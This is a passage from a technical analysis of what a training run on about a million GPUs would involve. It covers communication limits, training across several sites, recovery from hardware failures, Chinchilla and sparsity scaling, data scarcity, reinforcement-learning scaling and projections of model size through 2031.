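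At about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, the simulated runs could no longer finish within three months, no matter how many chips they used. The limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before a calculation or message can finish. The simulations assumed a latency of about 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its communication. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 of these steps in sequence for every update, so each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The largest models need so many updates that these delays alone would use up the three months.

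The example run is at a bit less than half of the lower of the two limits. Latency is hardly a concern, because the minimum delay with 256 layers is about 9 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 seconds per update. If the run used 8-bit arithmetic and reached $1.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, it would come close to the point where utilisation starts to fall.

That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that fast links connected GPUs only in groups of eight, that no chips failed, and that batch size grew as the one-sixth power of training compute. For the example run, their batch-size rule gives only 23 million tokens. The assumptions about fast links and batch size now look too pessimistic.

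GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs with NVLink, so engineers can divide each layer among more chips before any of its traffic crosses the slower network. In the simulations, connecting every H100 in the cluster at NVLink speed raised the limit twentyfold, to $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. The gain from 72-GPU racks should be smaller, because each GPU still reaches most of the cluster over the slower network. Newer chips also calculate faster, so they need more data per second to stay busy.

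The measurements of batch size probably matter more. If a company increases parameters and tokens together, the data grow with the square root of the compute. *Power Lines* then implies that the critical batch size grows with compute to the power of about 0.23. This is between the one-sixth in the main analysis and the 0.33 in an optimistic version, where the limit on good utilisation rose to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP. In the analysis's simplified formula, the limit grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 64 million tokens, instead of the 27 million the analysis's rule gives at $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, would therefore raise the limit almost sixfold, to about $10^{29}$ FLOP.

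Data movement should therefore not stop a million GB200s from training one model at reasonable utilisation. Nobody has published a test at that size, and real networks can perform worse than a simulator predicts. But the known limits would allow a run several times larger.

### Spreading a run over several sites

No single site is large enough yet, so a company that wanted to start such a run soon would have to connect several. The simplest approach is to put complete copies of the model at each site. Traffic for tensor and pipeline parallelism then stays within each site, and only the merged gradients travel between sites, once per update.

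Companies already split training across buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI. Meta has built a network layer called backend aggregation to join buildings and regions into larger clusters, including the Prometheus site in Ohio. It can carry 16 to 48 petabits (16 to 48 million gigabits) per second between each pair of regions.

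For the example model, one full set of 16-bit gradients is 136 terabits. A link of 16 petabits per second could carry that in just under a hundredth of a second, a tiny part of the 3.2 seconds each update takes. A mixture-of-experts model with ten times as many parameters would need ten times as long, which might still be acceptable. The traffic also has to get from the GPUs to the long-distance link. Meta's buildings typically have about four and a half times as much network capacity internally as they have towards the aggregation layer, so engineers have to merge gradients inside each building first.

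Epoch AI worked out a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt run on about 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect the sites in a ring. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, use 4 trillion of them for each token and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, each update would take about 4.8 seconds.

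Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange gradients. Light in the fibre takes 24 milliseconds to travel the whole distance, so the data can be sent in the remaining time if neighbouring sites are linked at 6 petabits per second. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches, compared with around $90 billion for building the data centres and another $150 billion for the GPU racks. Even if computation stopped during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

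The assumed batch size makes this look a little easier than it is. Epoch AI used a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, the critical batch size according to the formula in *Power Lines*. By that formula, a run at the critical batch size needs about twice as many tokens as it would with small batches. Using a quarter of the batch would cut the extra tokens from 100% to 25%, but the sites would have to exchange gradients every 1.2 seconds. The exchange would then take up to 18% of the training time, unless engineers overlapped it with the backward pass or paid for more bandwidth. They could probably afford the bandwidth, since the network is such a small part of the budget.

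Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power. A distributed run has more links that can break, and the company would need permits in several states. But a million GPUs would need only two or three large sites, which is far simpler than using 23. RL is easier to spread out because chips at different sites can produce attempts independently and need new parameters only occasionally.

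### Exchanging updates less often

Sites with slower connections can communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of updates without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange. A second optimizer applies this average to a shared model, usually with momentum, which carries over part of the previous changes. Every site continues training from the updated model.

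In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with exchanges every 30 updates. They compared the quality of these models with that of models trained with ordinary data parallelism on the same number of tokens.

| Model size | Change in loss, 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
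| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Loss falls slowly with compute, so a 1.1% penalty is like training with roughly a fifth less compute, judging by how much the ordinary runs improved between 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters. The 0.3% penalty with four copies is like training with about 5% less.

The penalty shrank steadily as models grew, and with two copies it disappeared. Charles and colleagues used their results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo beat ordinary data parallelism at those sizes too, with less than a hundredth of the communication. It also tolerated larger batches. Two large sites are therefore the most promising case for the method, although the model in the example run has about 850 times as many parameters as the 10-billion-parameter model. Google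 researchers have continued this work in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

If the sites in the example run exchanged parameters every 30 updates, they would do so every 97 seconds. They would need a connection of about 1.4 terabits per second, which is thousands of times less than in Epoch AI's design and well within the capacity of existing long-distance cables.

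The public internet is much slower. Epoch AI assumes a typical business connection runs at 10 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending one set of 8.5 trillion 16-bit numbers takes almost four hours. Volunteers or small companies who pool their GPUs over such connections have to train much smaller models, compress the data heavily or exchange it very rarely.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run distributed over the internet, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, using GPUs on three continents. It took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute of the largest frontier runs of early 2026. A successor with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would still take only about 1/170 of the compute of those runs.

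## Keeping the run going when hardware fails

The GPUs in a synchronised training run depend on each other at every update, so one broken GPU can stop a million working ones within seconds. The other GPUs in its replica (one complete copy of the model) need its partial results to continue, and the other replicas need that replica's gradient to complete the update.

To avoid losing all of a run's progress, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which holds the parameters and whatever else the run needs to continue. After a failure, they replace the broken part, load the last checkpoint on every GPU and repeat the updates made since it was saved. A run's goodput is the share of its time that produces lasting progress.

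### How often a million GPUs would stop

During training of Muse Wonder, Meta's frontier model, the company measured about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, as Lee and colleagues report. An interruption is any event that sends the run back to a checkpoint, so the figure covers software crashes and network faults as well as broken chips. For a single GPU, 47,000 hours is more than five years. For a million GPUs it is

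$$\frac{47{,}000\ \text{hours}}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.047\ \text{hours} \approx 170\ \text{seconds}.$$

A 100-day run would have about 51,000 interruptions.

The rate per GPU was similar in 2024. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' memory and 35 to network switches and cables. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs with a lower rate of interruptions per GPU. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about one per 83,000 GPU-hours if each server held eight GPUs.

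| Meta's records and targets | GPU-hours between interruptions | Interval with a million GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 51,000 | 3.0 minutes |
| Later job, about 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 5.0 minutes |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| Muse Wonder | 47,000 | 2.8 minutes |
| After further fixes in 2026 | 54,000 | 3.2 minutes |
| Next target | 100,000 | 6.0 minutes |

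Blackwell racks are harder to keep running than older servers because NVLink joins 72 GPUs instead of eight. Meta's Prometheus cluster has more than 600,000 of these connections, and even a slight loss of signal quality makes them drop out and reconnect. Early in the deployment, Meta had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). At that rate, a run on a million GPUs would be interrupted more than once a second. Within a year Meta cut the rate by 99%, to about 11 a day for every 8,000 GPUs, partly by monitoring the links continuously and stress-testing racks before use.

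Eleven interruptions a day means only 17,500 GPU-hours between them, far below the 47,000 for Muse Wonder. The two figures probably cover different periods or count different events. Meta's next target is two interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs, slightly better than its record on the 32,000-GPU job.

### How often to save, and where

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* works out the best compromise. Let $c$ be the time a save takes, $t$ the time between saves and $M$ the average time between failures. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys $t/2$ of work on average. The share of time lost is

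$$L = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}.$$

It is smallest when both terms are equal, at $t = \sqrt{2cM}$, which gives

$$L = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{M}}.$$

Epoch AI estimated that each save took about 2.5 seconds for Llama 3. The best interval between saves was about four minutes, with 2.1% of the time lost. With the same save time and a failure every 170 seconds, the best interval falls to 29 seconds and the loss rises to 17%. The loss grows with the square root of the failure rate, so a hundred times as many failures raise it only tenfold, as long as saves remain short compared with the time between failures.

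But a million GPUs would train a larger model than Llama 3. The 8.5-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs a checkpoint of about 102 terabytes if the optimizer keeps three four-byte numbers per parameter. Meta's storage for Llama 3 accepted two terabytes per second, so one save would take 51 seconds. The simple formula is inaccurate when saves are this slow. Epoch AI's fuller version, which allows for several failures between two saves, implies the run would take almost twice as long as one without failures, even if every restart were instant.

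Storing checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs is much faster. If the million GPUs divide the work evenly, each sends only 0.1 gigabytes to each of four others. At 50 gigabytes per second, this takes about eight milliseconds, so the run could save after every 3.2-second update and lose a little over 1% of its time to saving and repeated work.

Failures can also destroy the saved data, which is why Epoch AI assumes four copies. Two would usually be enough if failures were independent. If a lost copy takes ten seconds to replace, there is about a 0.3% chance that, at some point in the 100-day run, the GPU holding the only remaining copy fails before the replacement is ready. But a power cut or a fire can destroy many copies at once, so the run still needs occasional checkpoints on ordinary storage.

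### Why restarting everything stops working

The checkpoint formula leaves out the time needed to restart the run. Salpekar and colleagues measured the stages of a full restart at Meta. Finding a replacement can take up to five minutes if the job gives back all its GPUs and asks for new ones, but much less if spares are standing by. The GPUs then have to reconnect, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Loading the software and the checkpoint takes about as long at any size. The first update can take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds normally, because the software has to prepare its data and compile code.

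Recovering from a failure took about ten minutes on 98,000 GPUs, even after a lot of work to shorten it. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. With a ten-minute recovery each time, that leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

With a million GPUs, reconnecting alone would take longer than the 170 seconds between interruptions. Suppose the whole restart still took only ten minutes and any new failure forced it to begin again. If failures arrive at random, an attempt would succeed with a probability of

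$$e^{-600/170} \approx 3\%.$$

The cluster would spend about 97% of its time restarting. A million-GPU run therefore depends on repairing one part while the rest keeps working.

### Spare GPUs in every rack

When a layer's parameters are split across a rack, a replacement GPU outside the rack is little use because its connection is too slow. So Meta uses 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and keeps eight as spares. If a GPU fails, a spare takes over its share of the parameters. The run still stops briefly, but it can resume without anyone finding or repairing hardware.

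*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) compares this arrangement with alternatives in a model of a Meta cluster with about 74,000 GPUs. The arrangement delivered about 2% more useful training than using all 72 GPUs in each rack and keeping whole racks in reserve, because idle GPUs leave more power for the working ones. Still, only 68.5% of GPU time was productive. About 12.5% went to idle spares and most of the rest to interruptions. Quirk and colleagues assumed that software needs one minute to detect a fault and another six to restart the job.

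Epoch AI expected spares to take up far less of the cluster, under 0.4% compared with 11% in Meta's racks. It calculated that a million H100s in servers of eight would have 20 server failures an hour, so 480 spare servers would cover a full day of repairs. Spare GPUs can run less urgent jobs until the main run needs them, which recovers part of their cost. But Meta's arrangement still leaves only about 889,000 of a site's million GPUs for the main run.

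### Dropping one replica

Since all replicas hold the same parameters, the run can continue without one of them. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. When they shut down one replica, the other eleven regrouped after a 60-second timeout, repeated the unfinished update and carried on at their usual speed.

Once the failed replica has restarted, it rejoins by fetching the latest parameters from a healthy replica while the others compute the next update. It contributes a gradient of zero to that update, so all 12 replicas are identical again after they add up their gradients and apply the result. The healthy replicas don't have to go back to an old checkpoint.

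Salpekar and colleagues put the total stall at three minutes per failure. Repairs still take ten minutes, but for seven of them the cluster runs with 11 of its 12 replicas. With a failure every 18 minutes, the productive share is

$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%.$$

The three-minute figure is partly a projection. In the test, the stalls totaled almost five minutes, which would give about 72%. A bug caused 45 seconds of this, and a system that prevents abrupt changes in power use caused another 45. The team found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test at full size.

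Temporarily losing replicas doesn't seem to harm the model. In experiments on 256 GPUs, the team trained small models on 500 billion tokens and removed up to three replicas at a time, in some cases for 4,000 updates. The loss fluctuated more but ended at the level it would have reached without failures. Some doubt remains because the experiments were small, but a missing replica mainly shrinks the batch, which is unlikely to do much damage.

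With a million GPUs, three or four replicas would be under repair at any moment. In the earlier layout with 1,024 replicas, this would cost about 0.35% of capacity. The three-minute stall is a much bigger problem, because it is longer than the time between interruptions. Small replicas also need more memory per GPU, since each replica has to hold all the parameters and optimizer values. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas for this reason.

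### Slow hosts and silent errors

Sometimes a host (a server with its GPUs) is merely slow. Because all the others wait for it, every host looks slow, and engineers have to find the one responsible among tens of thousands. Meta's software records how long each GPU spends in shared operations such as adding up gradients. The slow GPU arrives last and hardly has to wait, so it has the shortest time. When a run stops completely, the software traces which GPUs are waiting for which others until it finds the one holding them all up.

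The analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues tested it with about 1,500 artificial failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs. It found the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the others.

Silent errors are harder to find, because a chip that returns a wrong number doesn't stop or slow down. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 of 678 interruptions involved silent errors or invalid numbers. Engineers traced them to seven hosts, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Any checkpoint saved after such an error contains it too, so engineers may have to go back to a much older one.

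Meta now looks for unreliable hosts by repeatedly running the same short training job on them, with settings that should make every result identical. Any difference points to a faulty chip. At the same rate, a million-GPU run would have around 220 unreliable hosts over a comparable period, far too many to investigate when each investigation takes days.

### What a million-GPU run would lose

Microsoft reported losing 51 hours to overhead in a run of roughly 510 hours while training MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200s, a goodput of 90%. The cluster was stopped for 14 of those hours and spent 6.5 repeating work. The largest loss was 18 hours in which the run continued more slowly than normal because of checkpoints, network trouble, memory shortages or degraded hardware, so preventing stops would recover only part of the lost time.

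Meta achieved a productive share of more than 85% when pretraining Muse Wonder and more than 90% in its RL runs. RL probably does better because its GPUs depend less on each other. If the pretraining figure leaves out idle spares, the productive share of all installed GPUs was closer to 76%.

To spend 85% of its time training, a cluster of a million GPUs could lose no more than about 25 seconds to each interruption. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could lose about four minutes. If Meta met its target of 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, the limit for a million GPUs would rise to 54 seconds.

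Even a 25-second recovery looks possible. Meta's timeout is three times as long as one of its updates, so the equivalent for 3.2-second updates would be about ten seconds. Regrouping takes a few seconds, and repeating the update takes another three. But this leaves almost no time for the stall when a replica rejoins, which took about 100 seconds in Meta's test. Nobody has published a demonstration at this speed and size. There is also little evidence on which combination of remedies works best. *FailBench* (Aljbab, 2026) found no earlier study that compared them on one cluster with the same faults.

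Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures don't practically limit the size of a run. The time between failures would shrink to the time it takes to save a model like Llama 3 only at about 70 million GPUs when saving to storage, or about 560 million when saving to GPU memory. These limits assume that detecting failures and recovering from them takes almost no time. In practice, these steps cause most of the delay, and engineers have to shorten them roughly in proportion as clusters grow.

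Larger runs therefore lose a larger share of their compute to failures, and that share rises steeply if recovery doesn't get faster. With 85% goodput and one GPU in nine as a spare, a site with a million GB200s would deliver about $6.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days instead of $8.6 \times 10^{27}$. Training compute usually grows four to five times a year, so the difference equals a little over two months of growth.

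## Data, model size and the gain from ten times more compute

The million-GPU run in the earlier examples trains a model with 8.5 trillion parameters on 170 trillion tokens. Those numbers come from research on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. That research also produced a formula for the loss, which gives a first estimate of what a larger run would gain.

### The Chinchilla formula

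In the early 2020s, developers trained most of their largest language models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this wasted compute. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

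Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the irreducible loss. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to its limited training data. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can enlarge the model only by cutting the data. As compute grows, the loss falls most if model size and data increase at about the same rate.

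To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and nearly five times as much training data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb.

The published coefficients were slightly wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts, then repeated the fit. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's own other methods. It turned out that the original team had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. The corrected formula is

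$$L = 1.8172 + 482.01\,N^{-0.3478} + 2085.43\,D^{-0.3658}$$

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter again. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms the original advice.

### The loss at ten times the compute

With 20 tokens per parameter, training takes $6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$ FLOP. For the million-GPU run,

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{8.6 \times 10^{27}}{120}} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{12}, \qquad D = 20N \approx 1.7 \times 10^{14}.$$

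The table compares this run with a run of $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, a plausible size for the largest models of 2026, and with one ten times that size.

| | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 3.3 trillion | 8.5 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
| Tokens | 66 trillion | 170 trillion | 208 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
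| Error from limited data | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Total loss | 1.857 | 1.846 | 1.844 |

Ten times more compute removes 34% of the reducible loss but only 0.7% of the total. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 15.6% to 15.8%, and a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. With the original 2022 coefficients, the reductions in loss are 29% and 1.2%. Specific abilities may improve much more than the total loss does.

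The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest runs with a fixed budget used $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, almost three million times less than the million-GPU run. Even Chinchilla used about 15,000 times less. The standard error of $E$ is 0.03, about as large as all the reducible loss in the table, so the third decimal of the total means very little. The percentage of reducible loss removed is more reliable because it depends mainly on the exponents. Moving both exponents up or down by one standard error gives a reduction of 32% to 35%.

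This still assumes that the formula holds outside the range it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) tested it on a published set of training runs and found that the error was 0.77 within that range but about three times as large, 2.46, for the most distant predictions. The paper's new formula roughly halved the error within the range, to 0.41, but did little better far outside it, at 2.32. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices in training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

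The ideal ratio of data to parameters is uncertain too. For runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' results are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The ideal split for the million-GPU run could therefore be anywhere from 19 trillion parameters and 76 trillion tokens to 6 trillion parameters and 240 trillion tokens. The choice has little effect on the loss. In the corrected formula, the reducible loss at either extreme is less than 3% higher than at 20 tokens per parameter.

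### Sparse models need more data

The example so far uses a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ in the $6ND$ rule counts only the active parameters, so additional experts let the model store more without adding much computation.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, has used published experiments to estimate the benefit of sparsity. A model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones does about as well as a dense model trained with three times the compute. With thirty times as many, the multiplier is about six. A developer gets this gain only once, when it makes its models sparser. If a larger run has the same sparsity as its predecessor, the multiplier applies to both and doesn't add to the improvement between them.

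Sparse models also need more tokens per active parameter, by roughly the same factors of three and six. Nesov starts from 40 tokens per parameter for dense models, which is what Meta found for Llama 3, and arrives at 120 and 240. Applied to the million-GPU run, his ratios give very different models:

| Type of model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Ideal training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
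| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 8.5 trillion | 8.5 trillion | 170 trillion tokens |
| 8 times as many total as active | 3.5 trillion | 28 trillion | 415 trillion tokens |
| 30 times as many total as active | 2.4 trillion | 73 trillion | 590 trillion tokens |

There may not be enough data to train the sparse models. Nesov assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, perhaps half of it text. Epoch AI has estimated the stock of high-quality data at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Either amount would be enough for the dense model, but the sparse models need more than 300 trillion tokens.

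### What a developer can do about the shortage

One option is to put the additional compute into a larger model and keep the data as they are. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer with 66 trillion tokens that made its model ten times larger would cut the reducible loss by 30%, nearly as much as the 34% from growing data and model together. A second tenfold increase with the same data would cut the reducible loss by only 19%, because the error from limited data remains. The larger model would also need about ten times as much computation for each token of an answer, instead of about three times as much under balanced growth.

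Developers can also train on the same text several times. The Chinchilla experiments don't cover this, since every run made less than one full pass through its data. Nesov suggests making up for a data shortage equally with repetition and a larger model. If a run needs four times as many tokens as exist, for example, the developer would go through the data twice and give the model twice as many active parameters as would otherwise be ideal. Nesov considers this plausible for up to four or five passes.

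Synthetic data, which other models write, is a third source. A model with 3.3 trillion active parameters needs about $6.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to write 100 trillion tokens, which is only 8% of the million-GPU run's compute. The share of chip time would be higher, because generation uses chips less efficiently than training does. Producing text that the new model can learn from is a harder problem than supplying the compute.

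There is good evidence that better data can replace compute. Beren Millidge points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to having more data and data much closer to the skills developers want. An older example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one's outputs and kept 97% of its performance with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It's less clear how well this method works at the frontier, where a developer has no stronger model to learn from.

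### What reinforcement learning adds

Part of a million-GPU run would go to reinforcement learning, which has a different scaling curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how success on new maths problems grows with RL compute $C$. An S-shaped curve fitted the results best:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

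$R_0$ is the success rate before RL, $A$ is the ceiling, $B$ sets the steepness, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain. For example, if $B = 1$, a developer using a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ gets 9% of the possible gain. Ten times more compute raises this to 50%, and another factor of ten raises it to 91%. The next tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. Whether ten times more RL is worth the cost therefore depends heavily on where the developer is on the curve.

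Better methods can raise the ceiling. In one of the experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models also help. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), Khatri and colleagues' larger mixture-of-experts model matched an 8-billion-parameter dense model with a sixth of the RL compute.

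A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of Khatri and colleagues' longest run closely predicted the result at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports reliable predictions in maths up to about twice the fitted compute, but noisier ones in coding and planning. Nobody has shown that such curves can predict the effect of ten times more RL compute.

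Well below the ceiling, the curve is close to log-linear, so each tenfold increase in compute gives about the same gain. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL stage of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for steady log-linear gains over many thousands of steps.

Small improvements in pretraining loss seem to carry over into RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess, where a computer can check every move. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them with RL to solve puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL, and models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

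The ideal share of compute for RL also rose as budgets grew, from 5% to 32% for the chess model with 20 million parameters. These models are tiny, but the result suggests that a million-GPU run should devote a substantial part of its compute to RL.

Developers could once improve a model with RL using relatively little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. At that share, a developer can do ten times more RL and increase its total compute by only a third. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the time developers scaled up RL, written reasoning and inference compute. But once RL takes a third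 or half of the total, doing ten times more of it requires several times as many chips.

RL gains also spread unevenly to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, and suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on those conditions.

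### One projection to 2031

Nesov combined compute, sparsity and the data shortage in a 2026 projection of the largest models. This is one analyst's estimate and depends on several guesses about how many chips companies will have. He assumes three months of pretraining in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, and 200 trillion tokens of unique data.

| Year | Pretraining FLOP | Active parameters | Total parameters | Ideal data as a multiple of unique data | Passes over the data |
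| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 10 | 3.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 15 | 3.9 |

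The leap in total parameters in 2028 comes from hardware. To serve a model at a reasonable speed, a company must fit it in the memory of a few racks. Nesov expects racks with several times more memory to be common by then, which would let developers raise the ratio of total to active parameters from eight to thirty.

His 2028 run is slightly larger than the $1.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP that a million GB200s could supply in 8-bit arithmetic, so his estimate of its benefits applies almost directly to a million-GPU run. The 2028 run uses 15 times as much compute as the 2026 model. Greater sparsity doubles that factor to 30, and he guesses that the data shortage reduces it to about 20.

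Nesov estimates the gain from 20 times more compute by comparing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with earlier models. He thinks Mythos 5 used about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. A twentieth of that is only about a third of the compute he believes went into the base model shared by GPT-4o and the much later GPT-5.1. But that base model was probably smaller than ideal for its compute, and he supposes that this cancels out the difference. He therefore expects the 2028 model to be ahead of the 2026 one by about as much as Mythos 5 is ahead of GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. He expects the gain from 2028 to 2031 to be about two-thirds as large, because compute grows only elevenfold, sparsity stays the same and the data shortage gets worse.

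The comparison probably overstates the effect of compute, because developers also improved their data and RL methods between those models. Nesov can only try to set these differences aside. The compute figures are also guesses, since the companies haven't published them. As a rough guide, though, the projection implies that 20 times more compute produces about one noticeable generation of models, and that the next large increase will add less unless methods improve.

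### How much of past progress came from compute

Benchmark data offer a way to separate compute from methods. Ho and colleagues related a model's capability $C$ to its training compute $F$ with the formula

$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Models of one family share the same methods, so differences between them should come from compute. Using three generations of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues found an average $k$ of 0.168. Ten times more compute therefore adds

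$$0.168 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.39$$

units on their scale. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase is worth about eight months of progress. Llama 3.1 alone gives six months and Llama 2 alone gives ten. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 0.39 units correspond to roughly 9 points.

Of the 0.55 units a year, Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.30 to better algorithms and data. That leaves 0.25, a little less than half, for compute. The uncertainty is large. Depending on the Llama family, the compute needed for a given capability could have fallen each year by anything from almost nothing to a factor of 50.

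Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role. They analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Across all of them, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Even among models from the same developer, some use compute 41 times as efficiently as others. But for the best models, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. Ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

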